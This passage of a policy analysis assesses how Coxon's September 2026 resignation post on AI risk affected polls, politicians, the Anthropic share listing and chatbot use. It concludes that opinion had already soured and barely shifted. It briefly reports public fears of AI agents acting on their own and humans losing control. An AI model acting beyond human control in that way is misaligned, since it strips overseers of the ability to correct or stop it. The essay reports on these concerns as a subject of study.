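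Public First conducted the first large poll after Coxon's resignation, questioning 2,064 adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. The total of 63 per cent is not comparable with June's 27 per cent, because a person can see a moderate risk of something he considers unlikely.

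Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own, the loss of control that Coxon had described.

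Quinnipiac also asked, before and after his resignation, whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 per cent expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53 per cent did. The question isn't about extinction, and a person can find a chatbot useful while fearing its successors. Still, this is the cleanest comparison available, and it shows that opinion of AI had worsened well before Coxon's post and changed little afterwards.

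### Distrust of the companies

Quinnipiac's September poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Without earlier results for the same question, we can't tell whether Coxon made any difference. Related measures were getting worse before he resigned. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. The distrust extends to Britain, where three in five people were not fans of the AI giants, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026).

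The *Politico* poll asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity really believe it. About half of Americans said they do, and 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. If that sample resembled Quinnipiac's, then at least a fifth of the public must think the leaders are sincere and still not trust them. Being frank about the danger may therefore persuade people that an executive is sincere without persuading them that he should be in charge of it.

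### Wanting AI to slow down

Large majorities wanted slower AI development long before September 2026. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported this, as did Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). After Coxon resigned, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults a similar question, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results.

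| When | Reported by | What the poll asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Axios | Build AI slowly and get it right, or quickly despite mistakes? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| December 2025 | Balara | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 16% not sure |
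| May 2026 | Tech Newsday | Is AI development moving too fast? | 71% too fast |
| *Coxon resigns, 8 September* | | | |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Anadolu Agency | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four options should AI companies follow? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

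The two most similar questions produced nearly identical figures, 63 per cent in February and 64 per cent in late September. Pew's figure may be slightly low by comparison, because Pew let people say they were not sure, and some of them might otherwise have chosen "too quickly". There is no sign that more Americans thought AI was moving too fast after a post with 150 million views, several months of accidents and public appeals from the heads of the companies.

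Support also depends heavily on which options a poll offers. Far more people choose slowing down than stopping, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same in its own mid-September poll.

### Politicians and voters

Politicians reacted quickly. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who usually votes with the Democrats, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg found no reaction as fast or as bipartisan after the earlier warnings. The same week, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, according to Fortune (2026).

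Opinion on the pace of AI had barely moved, so the politicians' reaction looks more like shared awareness than an availability cascade. A senator who had privately worried about AI could now see that his colleagues and voters were hearing the same warning. But it is unclear how many of these politicians would have spoken without Coxon's post, because Altman had backed legislation in July to slow AI, and Pachocki's essay and the release of GPT-6 Astra came within days of the post.

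Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would benefit from it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. The Democrats had little to gain from this disapproval, since 23 per cent trusted them more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

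In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups supporting AI safety had done well, which made strong legislation more likely. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law.

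### Investors and users

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic reportedly hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a value approaching $2 trillion. It listed on 19 November and ended its first day of trading valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The shares fell below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were trading about 45 per cent above it, *Fortune* reported. Coxon may have had nothing to do with the later date or the lower value. If he did put investors off, the effect was too small to prevent the largest share offering in history.

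People also kept using the products. On 29 September, three weeks after the post, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Some people may have cancelled their subscriptions in protest without noticeably changing a total that large. Use had been growing alongside disapproval for some time. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found more Americans using chatbots while opinions of AI leaned negative, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had reported the same pattern in March.

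Continued use of chatbots is poor evidence that people accept how companies develop AI. Cancelling a subscription protects nobody from superintelligence, so a person can reasonably keep using a chatbot and vote for regulation.

Frontier AI development would already count as delegitimized in the United States if that only required most people to think it should not go on in its present form. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 per cent wanted companies to slow down or stop. But people had given similar answers in 2025, when nobody had heard of Coxon and the industry was growing fast. Such opinions do the companies little harm as long as voters rank AI below almost every other issue and legislators don't act on them. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

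Coxon's post shows that a danger can attract enormous attention after companies have admitted it. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of exposure, because he exposed little. He gave legislators no decision to investigate or manager to question. An internal record of someone overruling a safety warning would have provided both, and might have held legislators' attention longer, even if far fewer people had seen it.
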